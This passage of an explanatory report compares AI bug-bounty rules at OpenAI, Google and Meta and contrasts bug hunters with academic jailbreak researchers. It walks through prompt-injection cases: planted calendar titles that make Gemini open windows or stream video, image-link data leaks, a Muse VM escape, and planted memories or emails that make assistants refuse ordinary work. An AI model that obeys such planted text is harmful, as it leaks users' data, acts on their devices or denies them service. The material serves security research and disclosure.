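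A study of similar flaws in GitHub Actions suggests how long an old version can survive. One of GitHub's official templates, which summarised bug reports, pasted the model's answer straight into a command, so anyone who could influence the answer could change the command. In late February 2026 GitHub corrected the template to pass the answer separately as data, much as a parameterised query passes values to a database. The study, *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026), reports 519 findings from an automated search for flaws of this type, and 93 of them, about 18%, were in projects that had copied the template before the correction.

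Vendors have since become somewhat more open. In the summer of 2026 Elad Meged of Novee Security reported flaws in the default GitHub set-ups of Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's coding agents. Google published an advisory with the maximum severity score, 10.0, because its agent had not enforced a restriction set by the project's owner. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (2026), from that August's Black Hat conference, reports that Anthropic released several patches and assigned CVE-2026-54316 to a Claude Code flaw. The identifier covers this later work, not Guan's report.

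In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), Meged said that planted text only delivered his attacks. The flaws were in the software around the model, which approved a command because it looked safe and then published the output by default. Each of Anthropic's fixes closed one route, but by changing what counted as safe, it also showed him where to look next. Anthropic paid him every time. He thought the company was right to pay and had treated him well, but he worried that paying for one bypass after another let a vendor close each report without changing the underlying design. He preferred the title of Google's advisory, "Update to the Trust Model".

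## Bug bounty rules at Google, OpenAI and Meta

Meged's worry about paying for one bypass after another reflects an old difficulty. Bug bounties work best when each report describes one flaw that the company can repair, such as a website that shows one customer another customer's invoice. Companies can't repair a model's tendency to follow the wrong text in that way, so they had to decide which AI failures they would pay for. By 2026 OpenAI and Meta were openly paying for prompt injections that harmed a user, while OpenAI and Google still excluded ordinary jailbreaks.

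### OpenAI's first programme

OpenAI opened its first bug bounty on 11 April 2023, two days after Rehberger reported the image leak in ChatGPT. It invited security researchers, ethical hackers and technology enthusiasts to look for flaws in its systems (OpenAI, 2023). Rewards ranged from $200 for a minor finding to $20,000 for an exceptional one, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI launches bug bounty to keep its tech secure*. OpenAI offered nothing for getting a model to say bad things or pretend to do them because, it said, model safety issues are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

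Under an exception quoted by TechTarget, OpenAI would pay for a report about prompts and answers if it also showed a "directly verifiable security impact" on a service the programme covered. Reporting a web page that made ChatGPT insult its user would earn nothing, but reporting one that made it send out the user's email might earn a reward. Jailbreaks seldom had such an effect. Rehberger's image leak seems to meet the test, since private text left the service, but OpenAI decided not to fix it.

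OpenAI's programme attracted many people who might not otherwise have joined a bug bounty. Casey Ellis of Bugcrowd, which ran it, called the first response "noisy" in The Record's *ChatGPT’s maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs*. He said the less skilled hunters were keen to learn but not yet finding critical flaws. Many people probably sent in jailbreaks anyway. By July 2024 OpenAI had put a warning in capital letters above the passage on model issues, telling readers to stop and not skim over it.

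### Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks

Google began offering rewards for flaws in its generative AI products in October 2023. According to Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, the company received over 140 reports in the first year and paid more than $50,000 in rewards. About one report in six, or roughly 23, led a product team to make a change, a rate similar to that of Google's wider bounty programme. If Google paid only for those 23, the average reward was a little over $2,000.

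Google also found that many researchers were working on problems it did not pay for, especially jailbreaks. It gave three reasons for leaving them out:

- A jailbreak typically affects only the session of the person who types it, so Google finds it hard to judge the harm to users.
- Google rewards the first person to report a flaw, and it is hard to write rules for when two jailbreaks count as the same flaw.
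- A model may have an infinite number of possible jailbreaks, and stopping all of them may be impossible.

The napalm story shows why duplicates are a problem. If one hunter submits a prompt about a grandmother who reads out recipes and another submits one about a grandfather, Google could count one flaw or two. If it counts two, hunters can keep submitting the same trick with a different relative. A program like the one Zou and colleagues wrote could produce new jailbreaks in bulk, each worded differently.

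Planted instructions also come in endless variations, but a report of a data leak usually includes the route the data took, which Google can compare across reports. Two hunters might hide different sentences in a shared document and still send the data out through the same approved address. They have found the same flaw, which Google can fix by blocking that address. A jailbreak has no such route, because the harm is in the answer itself.

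Google's point about the user's own session is convincing for rude or embarrassing answers but less so for dangerous ones, because if a model helps somebody make a weapon, the victims may never have used the model. Google acknowledged that jailbreaks have "real, negative effects" and said it was still reconsidering whether to pay for them.

Hunters had also asked whether they could publish flaws in AI products. Google replied that its usual rule, which it summed up as "we buy bugs, not silence", applied. Hunters who wanted a reward had to give Google reasonable time to fix a flaw before publishing, but Google did not try to control what they disclosed.

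### Reports that staff cannot reproduce

Google's triage staff sometimes could not reproduce a flaw, even when they had a well-written report and a clear screen recording. Closely related models can respond differently to the same request, and further training can make a flaw disappear and later come back. Even an unchanged model may answer the same request differently. When an attempt fails, the staff cannot tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the attack works only about once in a hundred tries.

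An attack that works on 1% of tries takes a long time to confirm. A tester who gives up after ten tries will miss it about 90% of the time. The tester needs 69 tries for an even chance of seeing it work at least once, and 299 for a 95% chance. At two minutes a try, 299 tries take about ten hours, and the report may still be wrong.

Google said it would look for ways to collect the technical details its staff need to repeat an attack while protecting users' privacy. Hunters can help by recording the model they used and the full conversation. But they often cannot see the system prompt or tell when the vendor has changed the model, so even a carefully documented attack may no longer work when staff try to repeat it.

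### Google's rewards by type of harm

Google launched a separate bounty programme for AI flaws in October 2025. By then it had paid hunters more than $430,000 for flaws in its AI products, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google paid only a little over $50,000 of this in the first year, so it paid roughly seven times as much in the second, unless the later total covers a wider range of flaws.

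Google bases its rewards on what the attacker can do and on the product. It pays up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product, such as the Gemini apps or the AI features in Google Search, and up to $15,000 in a standard product, such as AI Studio or Jules. For attacks that steal sensitive data, the maximum is $15,000 in both groups and $10,000 in Google's other AI products. Google also accepts reports of attacks that copy a model's parameters, use server features without permission, or make lasting changes to a victim's AI environment.

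But Google put prompt injections out of scope, along with jailbreaks and alignment issues, where a model behaves in ways its maker did not intend. Since planted text is a common way to steal data from an assistant, the rule probably means that Google pays for reports showing the damage an attacker can do with planted text, but not for proof that a model follows it. Google paid Guan's team for making an agent publish its own key, which is consistent with this reading.

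Google said it did not think a reward programme was the right way to deal with problems in a model's content. It asked people to report these through the feedback functions in its products, which pay no reward, and to include details of the model and the context. Google's staff had lacked this information when they could not reproduce attacks.

Even an attack that does serious damage may earn nothing, as with the known issues that Google listed for Antigravity a month later.

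### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty

On 25 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a second bounty for problems that could cause real harm but might not qualify as security vulnerabilities. It listed prompt injection among them. A report qualifies if an attacker's text can hijack a victim's agent, such as ChatGPT Agent or OpenAI's browser, at least 50% of the time and make it do something harmful or leak the user's sensitive information. OpenAI did not state the rewards in its announcement.

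The list also included other harmful actions by OpenAI's agents, if the hunter could show that the harm was plausible and material. OpenAI accepted reports of ways to get around account bans and of leaks of its confidential information, including details of how its models reason. Staff can move a report between the safety and security bounties, so hunters do not lose a reward by choosing the wrong one.

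The 50% rule makes a report much easier to check, because someone who tries an attack five times has a 97% chance of seeing it succeed at least once if it works half the time. It is harder to tell whether an attack meets the threshold. In ten tries, an attack that works 40% of the time has about a 37% chance of succeeding at least five times, and one that works exactly 50% of the time has about a 38% chance of succeeding fewer than five times. Ten tries are therefore too few to settle a close case, and OpenAI does not specify in the announcement how many it uses.

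The rule also excludes some useful attacks, since a low success rate can be enough for an attacker, as Greshake's team had argued. Rehberger's intermittent attacks on Operator might not have qualified. A hunter can often improve the success rate by rewriting the planted text, as Rehberger did with Bard, but this takes time and does not reveal a new flaw. If the hunter waits until the attack is reliable enough to earn a bounty, OpenAI may learn about the weakness later.

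OpenAI kept jailbreaks out of scope, such as those that get a model to use rude language or give information easily found with a search engine. It said it might pay for other flaws case by case if they led directly to user harm and had "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The remediation condition is close to its reason for excluding model safety issues in 2023. OpenAI did not set that condition for hijacking, although it has no complete fix for prompt injection either. It probably treated hijacking differently because the attack harms a user who did nothing wrong.

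### What Meta paid for in Muse

Meta's bug bounty had already accepted some reports about its language models. Meta's examples were attacks that extract a model's training data, which might include private information. The bounty expanded to cover a much larger target when Meta launched Muse, a personal agent, on 8 September 2026. Muse can read its user's email, manage a calendar and run programs. Each user has a separate virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, on Meta's servers.

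Sheasha (2026) explains in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that Meta designed Muse assuming the agent might be under attack. The agent runs in an isolated part of the virtual machine and does not see the user's real login details. Another service, Sentinel, handles everything the agent sends to the outside world. Meta tested Muse with a private bounty and opened the programme to everyone on launch day. Rewards go up to $300,000, with up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects a single user.

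That is more than six times Google's 2025 maximum of $20,000, and the same amount Meta was offering in May 2026 for taking over a user's account. Equal rewards make sense for an agent that can read a user's email and act for them.

Meta published its Muse results on 2 November. It had paid about $1.2 million for 64 valid findings out of more than 630 submissions, or about 10%, according to eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained*. Across all its products in 2024, Meta rewarded nearly 600 of nearly 10,000 reports, or about 6%, according to its *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025). The average reward was about $18,750 for Muse and under $4,000 across all products in 2024. But a single award made up a quarter of the Muse total, so the typical Muse hunter earned less than the average.

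Meta described five of the rewarded findings:

| Reward | Flaw |
|---|---|
| $300,000 | An outsider could open conversations and access tokens on test machines |
| $90,000 | A web page imitated messages from Muse's browsing tool and made the agent take actions its safeguards should have blocked |
| $90,000 | Specially formatted text got past the filter that hides one-time passcodes in emails |
| $50,000 | A malicious Android app could open an attacker's page inside a privileged part of Muse's app |
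| $1,000 | Someone with access to a user's Mac could run code through Muse's automatic updates |

The largest award was for an authentication flaw that any web service could have, with or without a language model. A proxy, a program that relays traffic between computers, added a label to each request to the test machines, and the authentication check trusted any request that had the label. After engineers moved the system and added a second proxy, requests from outside could carry the label too. About four months before launch, a researcher used this to read conversations and access tokens on machines that Meta's staff were using. Meta shut down the service and stopped trusting requests just because they appeared to come from inside.

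Meta says it pays according to the maximum security impact it finds when it investigates. This probably explains much of the gap between the $300,000 for the authentication flaw and the $90,000 for prompt injection. The authentication flaw exposed machines belonging to an undisclosed number of employees, while a malicious web page affects only the users whose agents read it. The gap is therefore poor evidence that Meta considers prompt injection a minor problem.

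The $90,000 web page worked by imitating the browsing tool, a form of the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured. Meta said its classifiers now detect the original attack and 100 variations of it. eWEEK points out that Meta published no independent test of the classifiers and no figure for how often they block harmless pages. A fixed set of 100 variations is also a weak test, for the reasons Nasr and colleagues gave.

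### Muse flaws found after launch

Outside researchers kept finding flaws in Muse after it launched. One reported through Meta's bug bounty that an attacker could get into a user's virtual machine, which holds emails and files. Meta first rated the flaw SEV-2, the third-highest of its five levels, according to The Straits Times' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports*. In Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Drops 3.4%*, a spokesperson says the rating was a mistake and that Meta lowered it to SEV-3. The attack required the user to ask Muse to process a link to a malicious page and then select "allow" on a security notice. Meta has since made the notice more prominent.

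Security researchers at NebuSec went further and took control of a user's whole virtual machine. According to TechRadar's *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats*, the attack began when Muse converted a malicious web page into a document, and a flaw in the conversion let the researchers run code in the isolated part of the machine. They then used a weakness in Sentinel's handling of outgoing requests to send out the user's conversations and stored memories, which they could also alter. Flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the machine's operating system, then let them leave the isolated part and reach login details that Meta had kept from the agent.

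The controls failed one after another, but the researchers did not demonstrate a way into other users' machines or Meta's systems. Meta fixed the flaws before NebuSec published, and nobody is known to have used them in a real attack. Planted text might have got Muse to open the page, but the rest of the attack relied on flaws in conventional software, which training Muse to resist prompt injection would not have fixed.

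Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, cites internal posts about a "mad dash" shortly before launch to repair flaws that could let a Muse user break out of the virtual machine. At least one flaw could have exposed sensitive internal databases, according to an anonymous source at Meta and documents Koebler saw. The source called some of the repairs "half-baked" and said many senior engineers thought a massive data breach was inevitable. Such predictions are hard to assess from outside, and Koebler notes that a security push before a major launch is not unusual. Meta offers its highest reward, $300,000, for an escape that reaches its production systems, where one flaw could affect many people at once.

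### Invited programmes for jailbreaks

OpenAI does pay for some jailbreaks, in private campaigns that researchers apply to join. Each campaign covers a particular type of harm, such as biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. *AI Safety Bounties*, a report written in the first half of 2023, had suggested this format, in which a company invites trusted bug hunters to test its systems. The report also suggested open contests judged by a panel.

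Both formats avoid some of Google's objections. If a company chooses one harm in advance, such as help with biological weapons, its staff know what to look for and don't need to find a victim in the user's own session. A panel can compare entries at the end, so it doesn't need a general rule about which jailbreaks are duplicates. The prompt injection contest that Nasr and colleagues studied had an even simpler rule, awarding the prize for each challenge to the shortest text that worked.

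The supply of jailbreaks may be endless, but that is less of a problem when a company runs a private campaign to learn how well its safeguards hold up, because it can set a fixed budget and an end date. A standing bounty that paid for every new jailbreak would have no natural limit on its cost. But the company chooses who takes part in a private campaign, so it may miss people with unusual ideas and no reputation.

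Google said in 2024 that it would give grants to selected researchers to study jailbreaks and other problems outside its bounty, partly to find objective ways to classify their impact and identify duplicates. A year later, it still excluded jailbreaks from its new AI bounty programme.

### Whether rewards shaped the research

Rewards cannot explain why people began studying either kind of attack. Before OpenAI opened its first bounty, Greshake's team and Samoilenko had published their work on planted text, and Rehberger had reported the image leak. Zou and colleagues could not expect a bounty for their suffixes. The best evidence that money was not the only motive is that researchers kept studying jailbreaks in the first year of Google's bounty, after Google had told them it would not pay for them.

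Many of the later discoveries came from people who had reasons other than bounties to look for flaws. PromptArmor, Zenity and Varonis sell security products or services, and finding a widely reported flaw is good advertising for them. Academics need publications. The small payments for the GitHub attacks in 2026 would hardly cover the time spent finding them.

Rewards probably had more influence on what hunters put in their reports. To earn money from Google or OpenAI, they generally need to show harm to a victim, so they have a reason to go beyond making the model follow a planted instruction and find a way to steal an email or change an account. Rehberger had learned a similar lesson from Microsoft's handling of his Copilot reports in 2024. But security researchers already had the habit of demonstrating harm from their work on websites, so the bounties may only have reinforced it.

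Larger rewards may also attract more people. Meta received over 630 submissions about Muse within months, while Google received about 140 in a year for all its generative AI products. But Muse gave hunters more to attack because it could do far more than the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, and the hunters' tools had improved. NebuSec, for instance, used an automated system to develop its kernel exploits. The programmes differ in too many ways to show how much the larger rewards increased submissions.

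## Methods, venues and norms compared

Bug hunters differ from the academics who study jailbreaks in several ways besides rewards. The table shows the typical practice of each group, though some people, such as Greshake, have worked in both ways.

| | Bug hunters | Academic jailbreak researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A named product, with its tools and data | One or more models, usually without the product around them |
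| Attacker | A stranger who plants text for somebody else's assistant to read | The user |
| Unit of evidence | A working demonstration, with steps and often a video | A success rate over a fixed set of requests |
| Venue | A blog post, a vendor's advisory, or a talk at a conference such as Black Hat or DEF CON | A preprint, then a peer-reviewed paper at a machine-learning or security conference |
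| Disclosure | The vendor first, then the public after a fix or a deadline | Often a preprint, with a few days' notice to companies or none |
| Reward | A bounty, a reputation, or customers for a security firm | Publications and citations |
| What counts as new | A product or a data route that nobody has reported | A method that beats earlier ones, or a new measurement |

The difference in target explains many of the other differences. A product has an owner who can fix a leak, so it makes sense to tell the owner first and to count the same leak in another product as a new finding. No single company owns a weakness that most models share, so a researcher who finds one has more to say to other researchers than to any one company.

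### How each group works

Experienced hunters teach newcomers to start by listing everything the assistant reads and marking the sources that a stranger could write to, such as incoming email, shared documents and web pages. Next they look for ways to get data out, checking whether the app loads pictures from other websites or shows clickable links, and whether the assistant can send messages or open web addresses. If a product has both, the hunter plants text in one of those sources and keeps rewriting it until it gets the assistant to send data out. Hunters also test for older kinds of flaws through the assistant, such as whether it will fetch an address inside the company's network.

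Hunters following this routine give the model itself little attention. They assume it will sometimes follow planted text and look for what the product then lets it do. Some borrow a rule from cloud computing, where the provider secures the infrastructure and the customer secures what it builds on top. By that rule, the model's maker is responsible for how well the model resists manipulation, and the app's developer is responsible for the tools, pictures and data that the app exposes. If someone reports a jailbreak to a shop whose chatbot runs on another company's model, the shop will probably reply that it can do little about it.

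A jailbreak study starts from the model. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 on five harmful requests, including one for a phishing email and one for a fake academic abstract. Owiredu-Ashley is an independent researcher, but the method is typical of academic work. An open Llama model, retrained to write attacks, had up to ten attempts per conversation to make the tested model comply. Safety training made ordinary models poor attackers, and in preliminary trials GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write an attack. The three tested models also served as judges, scoring each answer from 1 (a flat refusal) to 5 (complete and usable content). A conversation counted as a jailbreak if at least two judges gave a 4 or a 5.

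Four of the 15 conversations (26.7%) ended in a jailbreak, three of them on the attacker's first message. Each pairing of a request with a model got only one conversation. If all 15 had been repeated tries at one task, the true rate could plausibly lie between about 8% and 55%. Owiredu-Ashley warns against reading any of the figures as a stable property of a model. A planned experiment with 6,000 conversations was dropped because of the cost. The 15 conversations took 65 minutes on four high-end processors, so 6,000 would have taken 18 days at the same pace.

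The attacking model also distorted the results. In earlier trials with longer conversations, it strayed from its task and began thanking the other model for its thoughtful insights. In the main experiment, it declined three times to write an attack, always in conversations with Gemini, so Gemini faced fewer attacks than the other two. Hunters rarely have to worry about a biased judge or an unreliable attacker, because they can check whether the made-up secret reached their server.

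### Why one success counts

One working demonstration is enough to disprove a company's implied claim that strangers cannot use its email assistant to read a customer's mail. Jailbreak studies usually measure how often a model complies with requests it should refuse, which takes more than one conversation to establish.

A bug hunter's single success also reveals a flaw that persists across attempts. When ChatGPT leaked conversations through images, the model wrote the image link on only some attempts, but the browser loaded the image whenever there was a link. One success was enough to prove that no software control blocked the leak. The next update might change how often the model wrote the link, but the control would still be missing until OpenAI added one.

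A low attack success rate also matters more to a company with many users than it seems to in a test. The table compares ten attempts by a vendor's triage staff with a planted email sent to 500 people whose assistants read their mail, assuming each try is independent.

| The attack works | Chance that it appears in 10 triage attempts | Chance of at least one success in 500 emails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 2 | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
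| 1 time in 10 | 65% | Almost 100% |
| 1 time in 100 | 10% | 99% |
| 1 time in 1,000 | 1% | 39% |

An attack that works one time in 100 would probably fail when staff tried to reproduce it, which is the difficulty Google described with hunters' reports. If the same attack were tried once on each person in a company of 500, it would almost certainly succeed at least once, and on average five times.

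The assumption of independence can overstate an attacker's chance of at least one success. Suppose that one in every 100 wordings always works and the rest never do. An attacker who sends one randomly chosen wording to all 500 people has a 1% chance of succeeding against everyone and a 99% chance of succeeding against nobody, though the average is still five victims. Sending a different wording to each person brings the chance of at least one success back to about 99%. Attackers can also test wordings on their own account first, as bug hunters do before writing a report, and send only one that works.

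An academic test that finds no successful attacks may be consistent with a bug hunter's report of one. If a researcher tries an attack 100 times and it never works, the true success rate could still be about 3%, since at that rate 100 failures in a row would happen about 5% of the time. At 3%, 500 emails carrying the attack would produce about 15 successes.

Comparing two assistants or checking a repair requires attack success rates, which bug hunters seldom report. Rehberger's estimate that his 2026 attack on Claude Code's auto mode worked 80% of the time is an exception, but it covers only one attack.

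Hunters can fairly reply that the fixes they ask for often make it unnecessary to measure an attack's success rate. Once an app stops loading images from outside sites, every attack that relies on them fails, however the attacker words the text. This does not apply to flaws that a vendor can only make rarer.

### Telling the vendor

Owiredu-Ashley got models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to comply with harmful requests and did not tell the companies before publishing. The jailbreaks presented requests as legitimate work, a tactic familiar from earlier papers, and Owiredu-Ashley explains that "no novel technical vulnerability was identified". The study omits the exact prompts, but other researchers can request them. Owiredu-Ashley also lists the release of the retrained attacking model as a contribution and expects people to use it mainly for defence. Withholding the four successful prompts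 protects the public less if anyone can run a model that writes more of them.

If hunters had followed this reasoning, they would have left most image leaks unreported. The technique was public by the spring of 2023, but Rehberger kept reporting it to vendors. His 2024 catalogue lists eleven products that had the leak, including Google Colab, a service for running code online. None of the later reports described a new technical vulnerability in Owiredu-Ashley's sense, but each company learned something new about its own product, and most then fixed the leak.

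The case for staying silent is stronger with jailbreaks. The companies already know that models can fall for a plausible cover story, they have no single line of code to change, and their standing bounties exclude most such reports. The transcripts would still have had some use, because they record which approaches got past current models, and a company can train on them or check whether its filters caught them. Sending them would have taken little effort. The suffix researchers, whose finding was more novel and no easier to fix, did at least warn companies a few days ahead.

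Academic ethics rules do not settle questions of disclosure, because university review boards mainly protect people who take part in experiments, while coordinated disclosure protects people who use the product and have never heard of the research. *ADVERSA*, for example, needed no review because it had no human participants.

Some academics may also not know where to send a report. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that many researchers did not know about the routes OpenAI and Anthropic offer. AI researchers knew even less than software security experts about bodies such as CERT, which coordinates vulnerability reports between finders and vendors. Longpre and others had already complained in a 2025 paper that reporting was neither streamlined nor compatible between organisations. As a result, according to *FLARE-AI*, people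 post many jailbreaks on social media, sometimes irresponsibly.

OpenAI's security form on Bugcrowd has seven fields, while the form run by MITRE's project on attacks against AI has 53. Only three of the 12 reporting systems let people report anonymously. Google sorts attacks on its models' prompts into four categories, accepts three of them for its bounty and sends complaints about content elsewhere. Researchers who find a weakness that affects several companies' models, such as the adversarial suffix, have to report it to each company separately, because recipients do not normally pass reports on.

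Longpre and colleagues built a single form to replace this routine. It defines a flaw as conditions or behaviour that allow a breach of a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. That covers jailbreaks and data leaks, whether or not the technique is new, so the *ADVERSA* results would qualify. The first questions sort the report by type, and the answers determine the later questions. Only six fields are required. The reporter can download the report as a standard machine-readable file or send it to several developers, coordinating bodies and incident databases at once.

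The design of the shared reporting form drew on consultations between June and August 2025 with 49 people from 32 organisations, including the big AI companies, HackerOne and Bugcrowd. Reporters wanted a short form, but companies wanted details, because "Claude" might mean any of several models, reached through a website, the API or another company's product such as Cursor. A shared form would spare a researcher from filling in the same information five times, and would help companies learn of flaws in rivals' models that they might otherwise never hear about. It cannot make a company act on a report, which was the problem Rehberger had with Devin.

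### Firms that sell defences

Many of the best-known attacks on assistants come from companies that sell security products, among them Zenity, PromptArmor, Varonis and Aim Security. Snyk bought Invariant Labs within a month of Invariant's report on GitHub's MCP server. The deal may well have been under way already, but the publicity is unlikely to have hurt it.

A demonstration can be valid despite a commercial motive. Microsoft gave EchoLeak a CVE and changed its service, which it had no reason to do for an attack that did not work. The motive can more easily influence the parts of a report that are hard to test, such as a claim to be first, a severity label, a memorable name, or the closing advice. That advice may be right, as Bargury's on monitoring partly was, but customers should look for support from someone who does not profit from it.

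Selection bias is harder to correct for. Security firms publish the attacks that worked on famous products and rarely mention the products that resisted them, so counting published reports doesn't show what share of assistants is vulnerable. Rehberger's August 2025 series is more informative on this point because he found flaws in every coding agent he reviewed.

Academics also have an interest in their results, since they need a high attack success rate when they propose an attack and a low one when they propose a defence. Peer reviewers did not catch the weak tests behind the twelve defences that Nasr, Carlini and their co-authors broke, because reviewers usually judge the method and the argument without rerunning the experiments. A vendor's triage staff do try to reproduce an attack, but they do not check whether the researcher's general conclusions follow from it.

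### Models tested without the product

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues observe in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that academic researchers often study a model in isolation, although in practice it is one part of a larger pipeline. They compared the assumptions behind the six most studied attacks on AI with how people actually use it.

The best-known version of this criticism appeared several months before the adversarial suffix. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that real attackers use simple tactics against systems built on machine learning, and that security staff have therefore not prioritised defences against sophisticated attacks. The title echoes a remark, "real attackers guess", that people from industry kept making at a research seminar in July 2022.

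The group searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm, and found no incident that involved gradient calculations. It then obtained data from a phishing website detector that a security company had in use. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data, and in a small sample of the rest, the attackers had used tricks known for decades.

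Apruzzese and colleagues explain this by arguing that attackers take the cheapest route that works, and that in a real system the model is seldom the only obstacle. Facebook's spam detection had several layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques, and a spammer had to get through all of them. Academic papers rarely worked out what an attack would cost. Of 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 88 dealt with attacks on machine learning and defences against them. Three of the 88 gave a cost in money, and none counted people's working time. Most measured effort by the number of queries sent to the model. In a 2021 contest to fool a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. The winners' attack took less effort if measured by queries, but the third-placed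 team may have spent far less time on theirs.

This evidence concerns classifiers from before ChatGPT, and a public database would miss attacks that nobody noticed. The group answers the question in its slides' title with "We cannot prove it (yet)". One academic reply is that gradients are a shortcut to what a patient guesser could find anyway. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) takes this approach, treating an attacker without gradients as running much the same search as the suffix program, but trying random changes and keeping the best. On that view, defenders can use a gradient attack to estimate how bad things could get, which they need to know before real attackers try.

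Testing an assistant's model without the product built around it can bias the results in either direction. Owiredu-Ashley tested all three models through their APIs. A company's chat app may have filters that the API lacks, so an API test can make the product look weaker than it is. The app may also display pictures, remember past conversations and read the user's mail, and an API test would miss any leak that depends on those features. *ADVERSA* could not have found the image attack at any sample size, because its tests had no browser to load a picture.

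Before 2023, academics had a reasonable excuse for not testing real AI systems. Apruzzese and colleagues point out how hard it was to find a working machine-learning system that outsiders could test for research. Since 2023, anyone with an account has been able to test the most widely used AI products. Apruzzese and colleagues also wanted companies to work more closely with researchers, for example by offering bug bounties and publishing diagrams of how real systems fit together.

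### Calendar invitations that hijacked Gemini

In 2025, Ben Nassi of Tel Aviv University, Stav Cohen of the Technion and Or Yair of the security company SafeBreach used a bug bounty in this way. They attacked Google's Gemini assistants on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant, working only on their own accounts. Schneier had drawn attention to the study through its abstract. They wrote *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) to refute the belief that an attacker needs expensive hardware, inside access or a background in machine learning. On their website, they say more bluntly that readers used to believe such attacks were "too academic".

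In the most striking attack, the planted text was the title of a calendar invitation.

1. The attacker sends the invitation to the victim's email address. Google Calendar can add a stranger's invitation without the victim accepting it. A user can restrict this to known senders, but the researchers expect that most people keep the default setting.
2. The victim asks Gemini about the coming week. A calendar agent fetches the titles and hands them to the main model, which treats the planted title as instructions. Google's defences against planted text either failed here or were not yet in place.
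3. Google allowed only the main model to start other agents, so the calendar agent could not operate anything in the house. Its output went to the main model, however, and when the victim next replied, the main model started the agent that controls home devices. Nothing required the victim's approval.
4. The window in the researchers' test apartment opened.

The same method switched on a boiler and the lights. On Android phones, where Gemini could launch other apps, planted text started a Zoom call that streamed video of the user, or opened a web address that contained the titles of six of the user's meetings. The paper covers 14 attack scenarios, but the researchers did not newly demonstrate all of them. They rely on a post on Rehberger's blog for an attack that plants false information in Gemini's long-term memory, and they describe, but did not run, a worm that attackers could build from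 the email theft.

The victim has to ask the assistant about meetings or email, which many people do several times a day. Nassi and colleagues could not decide whether this counted as one click or none, so they called it "1/2-click". Ravia had faced the same question with EchoLeak and chose "zero-click".

The researchers rated each scenario with a method adapted from a cybersecurity standard for cars. They judged impact by the worst of four kinds of damage: financial, operational, physical or to privacy. They judged likelihood by the average of six factors, each scored from 0 to 3, with higher scores for easier attacks.

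| Factor | Judgement | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | An ordinary laptop | 3 |
| Expertise | A computing graduate | 2 |
| Opportunity | Any time | 3 |
| Knowledge | The victim's email address | 2 |
| Preparation | Less than a day | 3 |
| User's part | A common request | 2 |

The six scores total 15 and average 2.5, just above the 2.4 threshold for "very likely". One point less on any factor would lower the average to 2.33 and the rating to "likely". None of the factors covers how often the model follows the planted title, so an attack that worked one time in 50 would get the same rating as one that worked every time. The paper's evidence is a set of working demonstrations on video, the kind a bug hunter would offer, although the paper looks like a measured academic study.

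The paper rates four of its 14 scenarios as critical: opening the windows, streaming video, stealing emails and the worm. It rates two more as very high and four as high. It gives the share rated high or worse as 73%, but ten of 14 is 71%.

Nassi and colleagues estimated the risk that would remain if Google adopted several defences, including asking the user to confirm actions that follow from outside data, and comparing what the assistant would do with and without that data. They assumed that an attacker would then need expertise in AI, a cluster of processors, detailed knowledge of the defences and months of work. The average score falls to 1.17, just inside the "unlikely" range, which ends at 1.2. They did not test this estimate, and part of it seems to conflict with their argument that attackers do not need special equipment. In the online contest against published defences, people who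 typed text into a web form eventually succeeded in every case. Most of those defences were filters or extra training, so the result is weaker evidence about confirmations, which do not depend on spotting an attack.

The team reported its findings through Google's bug bounty on 22 February 2025 and also contacted Google employees it knew. Google asked for 90 days to develop fixes, met the researchers online on 6 March and sent them a statement for the paper on 26 June. It had added confirmations for sensitive actions, improved its detection of suspicious links and deployed classifiers to catch planted instructions. Google said it had rerun the original attacks and many variations to check the fixes, but gave no figures. It called the techniques "theoretical" in the statement, although the researchers had sent videos of the attacks working on Google's products.

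The researchers presented the attack in August at Black Hat USA, as Witts (2025) reported in *Google's Gemini AI Agent Tricked By Malicious Calendar Invites*. They also gave a 45-minute talk, *Invitation Is All You Need!* (DEF CON, 2025), on 10 August at DEF CON, the hacker conference that follows Black Hat in Las Vegas. The report to Google, the long wait and the choice of conferences were typical of bug hunters, while the threat model, scoring scheme and survey of earlier work would suit an academic journal.

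### Hunters' findings in academic form

Rehberger had moved in the opposite direction the year before, writing up his blog's findings as an academic paper, *Trust No AI*, partly to help close what he saw as a gap between academic and industry security research. The paper sorts the cases by whether they threaten confidentiality, integrity or availability. Most of its evidence is demonstrations he had already published, with links to the original posts, and it reports no success rates. Nassi and colleagues cite it as well as his blog and Zenity's research, so the paper has given academics a stable work to refer to. In 2026 he also wrote up his August 2025 series as an academic paper.

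The section on availability covers a type of harm that hunters seldom report, because bounties usually reward theft or control. Planted text in an email could make Copilot refuse to summarise it. A web page could make ChatGPT refuse to answer at all by getting it to save a false memory telling it to do so.

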